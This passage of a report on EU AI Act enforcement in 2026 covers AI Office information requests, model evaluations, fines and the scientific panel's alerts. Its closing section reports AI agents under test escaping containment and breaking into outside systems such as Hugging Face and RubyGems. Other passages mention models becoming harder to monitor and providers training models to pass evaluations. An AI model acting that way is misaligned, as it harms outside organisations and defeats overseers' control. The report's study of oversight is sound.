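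The procedural rules of July 2026 do not settle whether requests under Article 91 are binding, because they cover evaluations and fining proceedings but not these requests. The word "shall" strongly favours the view that they are binding. As a precaution, the Commission could still send a second request in which it plainly threatens a fine for not answering. This would take only a few weeks and would remove the company's best excuse.

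### The first requests, August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, disclosed them to Euractiv two days later. Regnier said the requests had two strands, one on safety and security, particularly of the most advanced models, and one on copyright and transparency. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under Article 55, according to Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers in the EU.

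Accounts differ on how many companies received which questions. GRIP's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices* and Cornelißen say the requests went to more than 30 providers in total, while Euractiv gives that figure for the copyright questions alone. The safety questions probably went to fewer companies, since most providers have no model in the systemic-risk class.

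On safety and security, Virkkunen described three lines of questioning:

- **Security.** The Commission asked how companies protect their models, both with cybersecurity and by guarding the physical infrastructure. Virkkunen said that the aim was to stop people, or AI, from stealing a model. A thief could run a stolen model without the developer's safeguards, and the developer could not switch it off.
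- **External evaluation.** The Commission wanted to know how much access developers give to outside evaluators and what they do with safety recommendations from outside. An evaluator who can only type questions into a finished chatbot will miss things that one with access to the model's internal workings could find.
- **Monitoring after release.** The Commission asked how developers keep track of the way people use a model once it is public. Users try things that no tester thought of, so some risks appear only at this stage.

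In the copyright strand, the AI Office asked companies how they comply with EU copyright rules. It sent these requests to developers that had not published the required summary of training content or had not answered its informal questions about copyright.

The Commission did not name the recipients. Virkkunen confirmed that they included some developers of the "most advanced" models, but said the Commission had left out some providers because it had been in close dialogue with them for months. Regnier said in September that the requests had gone mainly to companies not yet in informal contact with the Office. Receiving a request therefore did not mean that the Office considered a company's models especially dangerous. In September the Commission would not say whether OpenAI or Anthropic had received a formal request. By mid-October Virkkunen had disclosed requests to both about incidents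 involving their agents, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relayed a Euronews report.

Christoph had suggested in May that the Office could either question every signatory of the Code routinely or wait until something went wrong. In the August round, the Office asked routine questions, but largely of companies that it did not know well or that had ignored it. This was a sensible use of a small staff, though it rewarded companies for talking informally, and the public learns even less from an informal conversation than from a formal request.

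Mätzler interprets the round as the end of a cooperative period. He says the Office now expects providers to have checked whether their models fall under the rules, written their documentation, appointed a representative, and either signed the Code or found another way to comply.

Very little is public about the answers. The Commission has announced no findings from them, and it is unclear how many companies replied on time. The best indirect evidence comes from the Office's separate questions about incidents, which suggest it was at least reading what it received closely enough to find gaps. According to Bot Mutiny, the Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests after judging that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient, and in November it asked both companies for more detail.

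### Does the Office depend on what providers say about themselves?

In November 2026 three civil-society organisations, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, sent an open letter to the EU's national leaders, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell. According to the summary by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the signatories object that the Act's most demanding duties rely on providers' own declarations. They call on the EU to build the capacity to verify what providers declare, for example about the computing used in training and the results of evaluations.

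The objection describes the system accurately. The provider calculates its own training compute, tests its own model and writes its own model report. It is also usually the first to learn of an incident and to decide whether it is serious enough to report. Even an honest provider can leave the Office badly informed, because it has no results to hand over for dangers it never tested for.

Many regulators, including tax authorities, start from self-declaration. Most people declare their wages correctly, partly because employers report the same wages separately. The AI Office has no equally regular second source. For instance, the Act does not require cloud companies to report how much computing a developer has bought from them.

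Heavy fines help less than their size suggests. They give a company's lawyers a strong reason to check an answer before sending it, and they make an outright lie very risky. But a fine deters only if the company thinks the Commission might discover the truth, so the strength of the objection depends on how well the Office can check the answers it gets.

The AI Office can check some of what a provider tells it against other sources. A downstream company may hold documentation that contradicts the provider's account, and a whistleblower may have test results that a model report omitted. Research groups such as Epoch AI independently estimate training compute, which would expose a reported figure that was far too low, but not one just below the threshold. Other public bodies can also help. According to Cornelißen, the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's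 GPT-6 Astra by 10 September 2026 and was testing both.

The Commission can also evaluate models itself, appoint independent experts and demand access, including to source code, according to its *Article 92* page. This is the strongest reply to the objection because it lets the Commission compare a provider's claims with the model's behaviour. If a provider reports that its model refuses to help with cyber-attacks, an evaluator can test this by asking the model for such help.

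Testing a finished model reveals much less about its history. It won't show how much computing went into training, whether the company abandoned a test that was going badly, or what an earlier version did inside the company before release. The Office needs internal records and people willing to talk to learn these facts, so the letter is right to single out compute. Evaluation results, the letter's other example, are easier to check because the Office or its experts could repeat a sample of the tests in each model report. The Office's AI safety team had 38 people in July 2026, according to Soares, so it would have to choose that sample carefully.

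## What can the AI Office do when information is not enough?

If a provider's documents and answers leave the AI Office in doubt, the Commission can examine the model, demand changes, take the model off the EU market or fine the company under Articles 92, 93 and 101 of the AI Act. Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755 sets out the procedure for evaluations and fines. It entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), eight days after the powers took effect.

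The AI Office prefers to start with technical compliance dialogues with companies, which the European Commission calls "a first tool of choice" in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*. The Commission keeps its formal powers for cases where those dialogues fall short.

### Evaluating a model

Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate general-purpose AI models on either of two grounds. It can evaluate any such model to check compliance, but only if the information it gathered under Article 91 is insufficient. It can also evaluate any model in the systemic-risk class to investigate systemic risks at EU level, "in particular" after a qualified alert from the scientific panel, which means it can act without an alert. In both cases the Office must first consult the AI Board, but it does not need the Board's consent.

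The compliance ground gives the Office a reason to send formal requests early. Strictly speaking, documents that a company volunteers are not information gathered under Article 91, so the Office could not use that ground to start an evaluation just because those documents were insufficient. The Office preserved its ability to use this ground by following up the voluntary documents from OpenAI and Anthropic with formal requests.

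A request for access must contain the same details as a request for information, plus the Commission's reasons. The Office may first hold a structured dialogue with the provider about its internal testing and safeguards. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) states that the Commission can evaluate models before release. However, *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act applies to models still in testing.

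### How much access can the Commission demand?

Article 92 mentions only programming interfaces, "further appropriate technical means" and source code, but Regulation 2026/1755 is far more specific. The right-hand column below gives examples of how an evaluator might use each kind of access.

| Access | Possible use |
|---|---|
| Programming interface (API) | Send the model thousands of test questions automatically |
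| Internal access | Work with the model inside the provider's own systems |
| Source code | Check how the software around the model applies its safeguards |
| Model weights, the numbers that training has set | Retrain a copy to see what it can do without its safeguards |
| Hosting infrastructure | Check how well the provider isolates the model and protects it from theft |
| System state during use | Observe and alter what happens inside the system while the model works |

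The Commission can demand every level of access that the provider's own employees have, and the regulation does not limit it to that. But the access must be appropriate to the evaluation's objectives. For example, the Commission would struggle to justify demanding a model's weights just to check a copyright policy.

Access to an AI system's internal state may become more important. Uuk writes that in November 2026 the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

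The Commission's decision must specify the technical means, the components and the time limit. It can also set minimum speeds, which matter because a test with 50,000 questions would take almost five weeks if a provider allowed only one question a minute. The provider must also remove any constraint that would materially impede an appropriate evaluation.

The Commission can also require the provider to switch off logging that would record what the evaluators do. A provider that could read the test questions might work out what the Office suspected, or train the model to pass. But logs also help both sides reconstruct a disputed test, and without them a provider will find it harder to show that an evaluator made a mistake. The regulation lets the Commission have logging disabled only as far as needed to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation.

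### Who may carry out an evaluation?

The Office can evaluate the model on its own, or the Commission can appoint independent experts to do so. According to Mätzler, the Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing and evaluation.

When it judges an expert's independence, the Commission must consider:

- whether the expert shares owners, governance, managers, staff or resources with a provider;
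- whether the expert has carried out evaluations for the Commission before;
- whether the expert has had contracts with the provider under evaluation, or with any other provider, over at least the previous 12 months.

The regulation requires the Commission to take an evaluator's ties to AI providers into account, but it does not ban evaluators that have them. An automatic ban would have been a mistake because it would have excluded organisations that recently tested a leading developer's model under contract, which are among the few with the experience the Commission needs. But the Commission has to decide how much each contract matters, and a provider unhappy with an evaluation's results will question that decision.

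Experts must declare their interests, keep what they learn confidential and maintain suitable security. A provider can submit reasoned objections to an expert's appointment but cannot veto it. The Commission may end the appointment if those objections "manifestly and unequivocally" prove that the expert fails the criteria. It may also do so if the expert fails to maintain suitable security or if new circumstances cast serious doubt on the expert's independence.

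The Commission normally finds experts through an open call, and it can keep a standing list from which to appoint them without a new selection. It can also use a procedure in the EU's general financial rules. But it can appoint members of the scientific panel directly, which could save weeks after a serious incident. The regulation does not address what happens if a panel member who supported an alert is then appointed to evaluate the same model, and the provider would probably object.

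### Demanding changes or removing a model

Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission may, "where necessary and appropriate", request a provider to:

- comply with Articles 53 and 54, which contain the basic duties and the duty to appoint an EU representative;
- mitigate a risk, if an evaluation has given rise to "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk at EU level;
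- restrict the supply of the model, withdraw it or recall it.

The word "request" is misleading, since the Commission can fine a provider that does not comply.

Oddly, the article's compliance measure does not mention Article 55, which contains the heavier duties for systemic-risk models. The Commission could fine a provider for skipping its adversarial testing, but it could not use that measure to order the tests.

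It is also odd that the Commission needs an evaluation before it can demand a new safeguard, while the article does not expressly require one before the Commission takes a model off the market. In practice, the words "necessary and appropriate" should prevent the Commission from using the harsher measure on weaker evidence, and a court would probably insist on that.

Withdrawing a model would be easiest if it runs on its developer's own servers, because the developer can cut off EU customers. But this would also cut off every European hiring tool and customer-service line built on the model, which gives the Commission a strong reason to hesitate. Withdrawing an open-weight model would be harder because users have their own copies, which the developer cannot delete.

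A provider of a systemic-risk model can avoid such an order by offering commitments during a structured dialogue. For example, if a provider offers to test its agents only on computers with no internet connection, the Commission can make that promise binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. This route is quick and suits a risk that the provider knows how to fix, but the public may never learn whether the provider had broken the law.

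### Interim measures

An evaluation can take time, and a dangerous model may be on sale throughout. Regulation 2026/1755 therefore lets the Commission order interim measures before it opens fining proceedings, including a ban on making the model available. The Commission can do this only if the matter is urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. It must also find that the evidence at first sight shows a breach of the Act (a prima facie infringement).

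Because of that last condition, the Commission could not use interim measures if a model turned out to be dangerous even though its provider had followed every rule. It would have to rely on Article 93.

The legal basis for interim measures is also open to challenge, because Articles 92, 93 and 101 do not mention them. Articles 92 and 101 authorise the Commission to set detailed arrangements for evaluations and fining proceedings, but a company could argue that a power to block sales goes beyond such arrangements. The Commission could reply that Article 93 already lets it restrict a model and that an interim order only does so sooner. Article 101 does not list disobeying an interim measure among the acts that can lead to a fine, and the regulation sets no maximum duration for such measures. A company that lost access to the EU market this way would have a strong incentive to go to court.

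### Fines

Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaches the Act, ignores a measure under Article 93 or refuses access for an evaluation, as well as one that gives a bad answer to an information request. The maximum fine in each case is 3% of worldwide annual turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher.

For a developer with a worldwide turnover of €40 billion, the maximum fine is 3% of turnover, or €1.2 billion. For a start-up with a turnover of €100 million, 3% is only €3 million, so the €15 million figure applies, which is 15% of the start-up's turnover.

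Actual fines may be much lower than the maximum. The Commission must keep the fine proportionate and consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, as well as any binding commitments and commitments made under a code of practice. A very large developer could afford even the maximum fine, and losing the EU market is probably a stronger threat to it. A fine near the maximum could put the start-up out of business.

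Article 101 also mentions periodic penalty payments, which in other areas of EU law grow with each day a company fails to comply. But the article doesn't expressly give the Commission the power to impose them, and it sets no rate. This is a weakness if a provider refuses to open its model to evaluators, because a single fine puts less pressure on the company to comply than a penalty that grows every day.

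### From preliminary findings to a fine

The Commission can use its investigative powers, including evaluations, before it opens fining proceedings. Once it has a case, it must send the provider its preliminary findings. The provider then has at least 21 days to submit a written reply of no more than 50 pages, plus supporting evidence. The provider can ask for more time if it gives reasons before the deadline. The Commission may ignore late submissions.

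The provider can see the Commission's file only after receiving the preliminary findings. It then gets the documents mentioned in those findings, with business secrets redacted. A small number of named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts normally get the rest of the file unredacted, but they may not show it to the provider. This lets them test the Commission's evidence without revealing a rival's secrets to their client. Neither the provider nor these advisers can see the internal documents of the Commission, the AI Board or the scientific panel, although the Commission can disclose what it needs to prove an infringement.

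If the Commission finds no grounds for a fine, it closes the proceedings with a formal decision. It can reopen them, for example if the company breaks its commitments, if the decision relied on misleading information, or if the model's systemic risks change significantly. If it imposes a fine, the Court of Justice of the European Union can cancel, reduce or increase it.

The Commission has five years to impose a fine, counted from the conduct or, if the conduct continued, from when it ended. A request for information, a request for access, an invitation to a structured dialogue or the opening of proceedings restarts the five years. For conduct that ended on 1 March 2027, the period would run out on 1 March 2032. If the Commission requested information on 1 March 2030, it would have until 1 March 2035. Further steps could extend the period to 1 March 2037 at the latest, ten years after the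 conduct ended, not counting time spent in court. Once the decision to impose a fine is final, the Commission has five years to enforce it.

These periods are long for an industry in which a model can be obsolete within a year. They let the Commission punish old breaches, but they put no pressure on it to act while the model is still in use.

### Standards for outside evaluators

The Commission's own evaluations will probably be rare, so much will depend on outside evaluators who test models as part of a provider's duties under Article 55. The AI Office is developing a system for scoring these evaluators on qualifications and independence, and presented a proposal to experts from 19 organisations at an online workshop on 15 July 2026. According to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, evaluators should have expertise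 in the risk they test for and be free from the provider's managerial, financial or operational influence.

The participants were broadly positive but raised concerns and suggested clearer criteria for financial and management independence. Financial independence is the harder problem because an evaluator hired by the developer has a reason to please it. The Office published its response on 21 October and describes it as its current view, which may change.

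A second workshop, planned for January 2027, will cover embedded evaluation. The European Commission's *Call for participants* defines this as giving qualified outsiders "employee-like access" to a provider's internal models, systems, staff and documents over an extended period. An embedded evaluator could therefore read internal records that are not covered by a test of the finished model.

The Office has asked experts for proposals on some awkward questions:

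- Should evaluators be able to see training data, logs of internal use and advance notice of new training methods?
- Who settles a dispute if an evaluator wants to widen the assessment?
- When may a provider redact or delay a report, and must the report show what is missing?
- Should evaluators have to rotate, or wait before taking a job with the provider?

The question about redaction may matter most to the public, because a published report could be more misleading than no report if a company can remove the worst finding without leaving a trace.

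The Commission could already demand employee-level access under Article 92, but only for an evaluation with a stated purpose. Embedded evaluators would stay longer and could notice problems nobody had thought to investigate. The workshop will not create a duty to admit such evaluators, but it could influence what the Office accepts as state-of-the-art evaluation under Article 55.

### Which powers has the Commission used?

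By 6 December 2026 the Commission had publicly confirmed using only its power to request information.

| Power | Publicly known use by 6 December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Requests for information (Article 91) | Used since 24 August |
| Evaluation of a model (Article 92) | None announced |
| Compliance or mitigation measures, restriction, withdrawal or recall (Article 93) | None announced |
| Binding commitments (Article 93) | None announced |
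| Interim measures (Regulation 2026/1755) | None announced |
| Fining proceedings and fines (Article 101) | None announced |

EU bodies have had access to some of the most advanced models, but none of that access is known to have come from an Article 92 decision. OpenAI gave the Commission access to a new model before the enforcement powers began. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reported that Anthropic was then under pressure to do the same with its Mythos model, and that Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said the Commission would make sure from August that it got access "if needed". Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) reported that the cybersecurity agency ENISA got access to Mythos 5 three months after Anthropic had released the model to selected partners. The Commission may learn a good deal about cyber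 risk from ENISA's tests, but ENISA is a separate agency and cannot enforce Article 55.

The Commission is assessing replies from OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their agents broke into other organisations' systems, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. Citing Bloomberg, Stanciuc reports that the next step, formal investigations, could begin as early as December.

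The European Data Protection Board and the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights have also called for strong enforcement of AI rules (WSGR Data Advisor, *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins*, 2026). In Uuk's summary, the civil-society letter of November 2026 urged the EU to follow its information requests with "the full escalation ladder", from evaluations to market removal and fines.

The Commission is likely to follow the ladder, but the Act does not require it to take every step. It could open fining proceedings against either company without evaluating a model. That would be reasonable for a late incident report, because dates and documents can prove the breach. If the dispute is about whether a company's safeguards work, the Commission should test the model first, because it would otherwise be relying heavily on the company's own account.

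## How does the scientific panel raise a qualified alert?

Members of the scientific panel who suspect that a model is dangerous or belongs in the systemic-risk class can start a qualified alert by writing up their reasons. If a majority of the whole panel agrees, the panel sends the alert to the AI Office, which then has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers. By early December 2026, neither the panel nor the Commission had announced an alert.

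### Who sits on the panel

Under Article 68 of the AI Act, as reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, the European Commission selects the experts and sets the panel's rules. Those rules are in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025).

Experts apply through an open call, and the Commission chooses among them, looking for scientific, technical and sociotechnical expertise. A candidate may attach a statement from a public authority vouching for their expertise. The regulation gives governments no role in nominating candidates, although Agence Europe's *European Commission formalises creation of panel of experts to strengthen AI Office* reported that each member state must nominate one.

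The regulation caps the panel at 60 members and sets quotas by nationality. Each of the 30 countries in the European Economic Area (the EU member states plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) should have one to three nationals on the panel. Nationals of these countries must make up at least four-fifths of the panel, or 48 of 60. The minimum of one per country holds only if a suitable person applies and the panel can still cover the fields it needs.

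The current panel just meets the four-fifths rule. On the European Commission's list, 49 of the 60 members are nationals of these countries. All 27 member states have at least one, and Belgium, France, Germany, Italy, Poland, Spain and Sweden each have three. Liechtenstein has none. The other 11 members include two each from Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States, and one from China.

The quotas are based on members' nationality, not where they work. Three members, including the chair, belong to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, and two more used to, according to the University of Cambridge. Under the quotas, these five count as Irish, Italian, Spanish, Austrian and Finnish. Some overlap is hard to avoid because few people research the risks of advanced AI, but the quotas guarantee less variety of outlook than the list of countries suggests.

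The panel members' current terms run until mid-2028. Suitable applicants who were not appointed go on a reserve list, which the Commission can use to replace a member who leaves early.

### Independence and pay

During their term, members may not work for a provider of AI systems or models. They also may not have a contract with one "which could affect their independence, impartiality and objectivity". The rule would be unworkable without that qualification, because anyone who has signed up for a chatbot has a contract with its provider.

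The ban covers the term of office, so former employees of AI companies can join. It also concerns the member's own contracts, and the regulation doesn't expressly deal with a member who works for a testing organisation that a developer pays to evaluate its models. The member would have to declare that arrangement, and the Commission could still find that it compromises the member's independence.

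Panel members must declare any interest that people could reasonably see as compromising, including the circumstances of close relatives. They update their declarations whenever something changes, and the secretariat publishes these with each member's CV. Article 68 also forbids members to seek or take instructions from anyone, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu.

The Commission pays members only for leading or contributing to tasks that the AI Office has requested. A member who writes an alert on their own initiative can claim some expenses but no fee. This keeps members from creating paid work for themselves, but it also gives them a reason to do the Office's tasks before writing alerts.

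The AI Office and the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, provide the panel's secretariat. The secretariat manages conflicts of interest, checks that members follow the rules of procedure and handles requests for help from national authorities.

### The two grounds for an alert

According to the European Commission's *Article 90* page, the panel may send a qualified alert if it has "reason to suspect" that a model either poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or meets the conditions in Article 51 for being classified as having systemic risk.

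Suspicion is a low standard that doesn't require the panel to prove a model is dangerous, which it could rarely do from outside the company. But the panel must be specific about the model and the risk. A warning that AI agents in general are becoming harder to control would not qualify, while evidence that one model can break into software used by hospitals across Europe probably would. A slow, society-wide harm to which many models contribute would be much harder to fit under this wording.

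The Article 51 ground is for models that the Commission has overlooked. For example, a small developer might release a model trained with 5 × 10^24 operations, half the Article 51 threshold, without notifying the Commission. A panel member who studies cyber risk might then test the model and find that it discovers software vulnerabilities as well as the leading models do. The panel could send an alert, and the Commission could then designate the model as one with systemic risk.

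Article 90 is untidily drafted. Its title refers to systemic risks, but the ground about a concrete risk covers any general-purpose AI model. The list of what an alert must contain then refers to the provider of the "model with systemic risk concerned". A provider whose model is not classified as having systemic risk might argue from that phrase that the panel cannot send an alert about it. The argument is weak, since the Article 51 ground would be nearly useless if it covered only models already classified that way.

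### Preparing and voting on an alert

Members can start preparing an alert at any time, without anyone's permission. In the example, the cyber specialist might recruit two colleagues to repeat the tests. They could also collect evidence at a hearing with outside groups, which the chair may ask the secretariat to organise if at least three members request it. The secretariat must publish who took part and what the hearing concluded, so a hearing doesn't suit a weakness that criminals could exploit.

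The finished alert must be "duly reasoned" and contain at least:

- the provider's point of contact;
- the relevant facts and the panel's reasons;
- any other information the panel considers relevant, including what it has gathered itself.

The panel then votes. The regulation requires a simple majority of all members, not just those who vote, so a panel of 60 needs 31 votes in favour. A vote of 28 to 12 would fail.

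The Commission justifies the majority requirement by pointing to an alert's potential consequences for a provider. A formal warning from 60 experts could scare off customers and investors even if it proved wrong. The requirement also protects the panel's reputation by preventing a few members from issuing warnings in its name.

This delays alerts, because the cyber specialist has to persuade lawyers, sociologists and biologists, most of whom have full-time jobs elsewhere and no special knowledge of software vulnerabilities. The panel could reduce the delay through its rules of procedure, which must cover voting by "silence procedure". Under that method, a proposal passes unless enough members object by a deadline, so those who don't answer count as agreeing. It is unclear whether the panel could use this procedure for alerts, since a provider could argue that 31 members had not made a decision.

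Once the vote succeeds, the panel sends the alert through a secure channel that the AI Office must provide. The panel can use the same channel to correct, change or withdraw an alert, for example if the provider fixes the problem a day after the vote.

### The AI Office's two weeks

The AI Office must evaluate the alert and decide whether to use the powers in Articles 91 to 93, which range from requesting information to removing the model from the market. If the Office decides to use none of them, it closes the alert.

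The AI Office has two weeks to respond after receiving a complete alert. This is quick by the Act's standards, since a national authority that asks the Office to look into an AI system may wait four months for an answer.

But the Office can extend the two-week deadline. At any time before it decides, it can ask for more information, and the alert does not count as complete until that information arrives. Suppose the panel sends its alert on 1 March, so the decision is due on 15 March. If the Office asks for the full test results on 12 March and the panel supplies them on 26 March, the decision is then due on 9 April. The regulation sets no limit on how often the Office can do this.

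Before it takes any measure, the Office must inform the AI Board, which can comment but cannot block the measure.

Neither Article 90 nor the regulation expressly requires the Office to tell the Board about an alert it closes without taking a measure. Member states would therefore be certain to hear about the alerts the Office acted on, but might never hear about the ones it dismissed, which they have more reason to ask about.

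If the Office takes a measure, the secretariat consults the panel's chair and appoints a rapporteur (the panel member who leads a task) and two contributors to advise the Commission on the measure.

### Must the Commission investigate?

Recital 163 and Article 90(2) give different impressions of what follows an alert. The recital, as published in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 163*, says the panel can send alerts "which trigger follow-ups, such as investigations". The article says the Commission "may exercise the powers".

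The article prevails because a recital cannot turn an option into a duty. The implementing regulation supports this reading, since it expressly provides for closing an alert without any measure. The best way to reconcile the texts is to treat the Office's evaluation of the alert as the guaranteed follow-up. The Office must read the alert and make a decision, but it does not have to open an investigation.

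The Commission can already use the same powers without hearing from the panel, so an alert changes little in law. It does add a deadline and a written record. If the Office closed the alert in the example and someone later used the model to attack hospitals, the Commission would have to explain why it had not acted on the warning.

There are good reasons to let the Office decide whether to investigate. The Office may already be investigating the model, or know from confidential documents that the provider has fixed the problem. If every alert led to an investigation, 31 outside experts could also commit the time of a small staff, even though the Commission would have to defend the result in court.

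The lack of any duty to explain why an alert was closed is harder to defend. The Office must give reasons when it refuses to let the panel help a national authority or refuses the panel's request for information. The regulation does not require it to give reasons for closing an alert, the most serious of the three refusals. A one-page explanation would take the Office an afternoon and would show the panel whether to drop the matter or gather better evidence.

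### How the panel gets information

Panel members can test publicly available models, read published research and talk to colleagues. The panel has to go through the AI Office to get internal test results or incident logs, because only the Commission can compel a provider to supply them.

A rapporteur can make a request only if at least a third of the members, or 20 of 60, authorise it. The rapporteur must show that the task would be impossible without the information and that the request covers no more than the task needs. The Office then has two weeks to assess whether the request is necessary and proportionate, taking trade secrets into account. As with alerts, it can ask for more details, and the two-week period does not run until it gets them.

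If the Office agrees that the request is justified, it "may" prepare a decision for the Commission to send the request to the provider, but the regulation does not require it to. If the provider answers, the rapporteur must promise to use the material only for the stated purpose and must describe how the panel will keep it safe. The Office can still withhold the material if it foresees a risk to data security or confidentiality.

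This procedure works poorly for alerts that members prepare on their own initiative. Only a rapporteur appointed by the Commission or the secretariat can make a request. Under the regulation, the Commission "may" appoint a rapporteur for each of the panel's tasks, so it need not appoint one for an alert it did not ask for. Without a rapporteur, nobody on the panel could make the request, even if all 60 members supported it.

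Access to the documents the provider has sent is also limited to the rapporteur and the contributors, normally three people. An alert needs 31 votes, so at least 28 would come from members who had not seen the documents. The three could presumably describe their conclusions to the other members, who would have to trust them, but the regulation does not settle how much detail they may give.

| Step | Members needed (of 60) | Who else must agree? |
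|---|---|---|
| Start preparing an alert | No minimum | Nobody |
| Ask for a hearing with outside groups | 3 | The chair |
| Request information from a provider | 20, including or in addition to an appointed rapporteur | The AI Office and the Commission |
| Send a qualified alert | 31 | Nobody |
| Adopt the rules of procedure | 31 | The secretariat |

### Can the panel warn independently?

An alert could embarrass the AI Office. If the panel warns about a model that has been on sale for six months, people will ask why the Office did not act first. Yet the Office controls access to documents that might support the alert. It also helps to run the panel's secretariat, which must agree to the panel's rules of procedure. The Commission appoints the chair and vice-chair on the panel's recommendation, and in 2028 it will decide which members' terms to renew. A member who hopes for a second term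 might hesitate to displease the Commission.

The Office has no vote on an alert and cannot stop the panel from sending one. The Commission can dismiss members for breaking the rules on independence or confidentiality, but not for giving an unwelcome opinion. Most members work at universities and earn little or nothing from the panel, so they don't depend on their seats for income. Cutting the panel's link to the Office would also leave it with no way to make a company hand over anything.

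Each side has a point about a different kind of warning. The panel is well placed to warn about dangers its members can find themselves, such as those an expert can discover by testing a public model. The Office's influence over staff and money is unlikely to silence 60 people with established careers. But the panel may never learn enough to suspect dangers that show up only in a company's records, and if it does, it needs the Office's help to find out more.

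Two changes would help without making the panel a separate agency. The Commission could promise to appoint a rapporteur whenever 20 members want to prepare an alert, and it could pay members for alerts that pass the vote.

### Does an alert have to be public?

No rule clearly requires qualified alerts to be published. The secretariat must publish the panel's membership, declarations, rules of procedure and hearing conclusions. It must also publish "opinions or recommendations" the panel gives as part of its tasks under Article 68(3), unless they would disclose trade secrets, confidential business information or the EU's strategic interests. The regulation does not mention alerts among the items to be published.

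The Commission could argue that an alert is not an opinion, because the regulation has a separate chapter on alerts, with a secure channel and no duty to publish. This seems slightly stronger than the opposing argument, that an alert is a kind of opinion because Article 68(3) includes warning the Office among the panel's tasks. Even if alerts do count as opinions, the Commission could rely on the exceptions to withhold most of their contents.

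Keeping an alert secret makes sense at first. Publishing an alert about a model that can attack hospital software would show criminals which model to use, and a provider that learned of a suspicion from the press could prepare for the investigators. These reasons weaken once the Office has made its decision. It could then publish the date of the alert, the general type of risk and the outcome, so that outsiders could see how often it follows the panel's advice.

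Members also have some freedom to speak for themselves, because the regulation does not stop them from publishing their own research. They must, however, keep confidential what they learn through the panel. Yoshua Bengio, for example, sits on the EU panel and co-chairs a 40-member United Nations panel that issues public reports. On 21 September 2026 the UN panel published a brief on an OpenAI incident, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). The panel warned that stopping the incident did not guarantee that people could keep more capable agents under control, but nobody is required to respond to that warning within two weeks.

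### What the panel has done so far

The Commission ran its call for experts from 16 June to 14 September 2025. It appointed the panel on 1 June 2026, more than eight months after the call closed and only two months before the AI Office's enforcement powers began. That left the members little time to organise themselves before their advice might be needed.

The panel's members nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a professor at Cambridge, as chair and Nicolas Moës as vice-chair. On 9 October the panel held a special meeting with Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen. They discussed incidents in which developers had lost control of models, whether people can still monitor how models work, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build more capable AI. The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026) reported that Virkkunen said the same day that Europe was "well equipped"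 for such risks and that regulators would draw on the 60 experts' guidance.

After the meeting, the panel contributed questions to the AI Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about these incidents. This is the panel's clearest known effect on enforcement. The European Commission did not say whether the panel used the formal procedure, with a rapporteur and 20 supporters, or suggested questions for requests that the Office was going to send anyway. The second is more likely, because the Office was already pursuing both companies. It is not known whether any panel members will see the answers.

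The panel's leaders, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Moës, joined the AI Board's chair at a meeting of the Advisory Forum on 16 November, as Uuk reports. Two days later Ó hÉigeartaigh told the Board about the panel's work, according to the European Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026). These contacts could be useful because a member state that knows the panel's concerns can ask the Office about them even if no alert has reached the Board.

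At the panel's meeting on 23 November, the AI Office explained where it needs scientific advice and invited members to propose topics. The panel then began to define its work on evaluation methods, the four risks specified in the Code of Practice, and socio-technical risks. The Commission called this "scoping", so the panel was still deciding what to study almost six months after its appointment.

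The Commission's report on that meeting does not mention an alert. Alerts may be confidential, so the panel may have sent one, but there are two reasons to think it has not. The panel's work was at an early stage, and the Office was already investigating the most obvious candidates, OpenAI and Anthropic, so an alert about either company in October would have called for an investigation that had already begun.

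For well-known incidents, a meeting with the vice-president is quicker than a vote of 60 people. Alerts are likely to matter more when the Office isn't watching a model, such as the small developer's model in the example, or when it knows about a danger but hesitates to act.

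## What did the agent incidents of 2026 show about the Act's reach?

By the end of July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed that models under test had got onto the internet and broken into other organisations' computers. These incidents gave the AI Office its first real case. They also raised the question of whether the AI Act, as a law about products, can cover a model that nobody has put on the market. The Act is unclear on this point.

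### The incidents

The most serious of OpenAI's known incidents happened in July. Its models escaped from an internal cybersecurity test and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The incident also affected customers in the EU, according to Bot Mutiny. Anthropic disclosed that one of its Claude models had reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

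In an earlier incident, in May, OpenAI agents got into RubyGems, an online registry of software components. Its operator accepted no new users for four days from 12 May and deleted over 500 malicious files, as The Brussels Times' *OpenAI confirms autonomous AI breaches* (2026) reported. OpenAI's role became public only on 11 September, when independent security researchers revealed it. They said the agents had tried to exploit a newly discovered security flaw. OpenAI replied that the agents had only carried out harmless tasks and gathered public information, and that it could not confirm the claim about the flaw.

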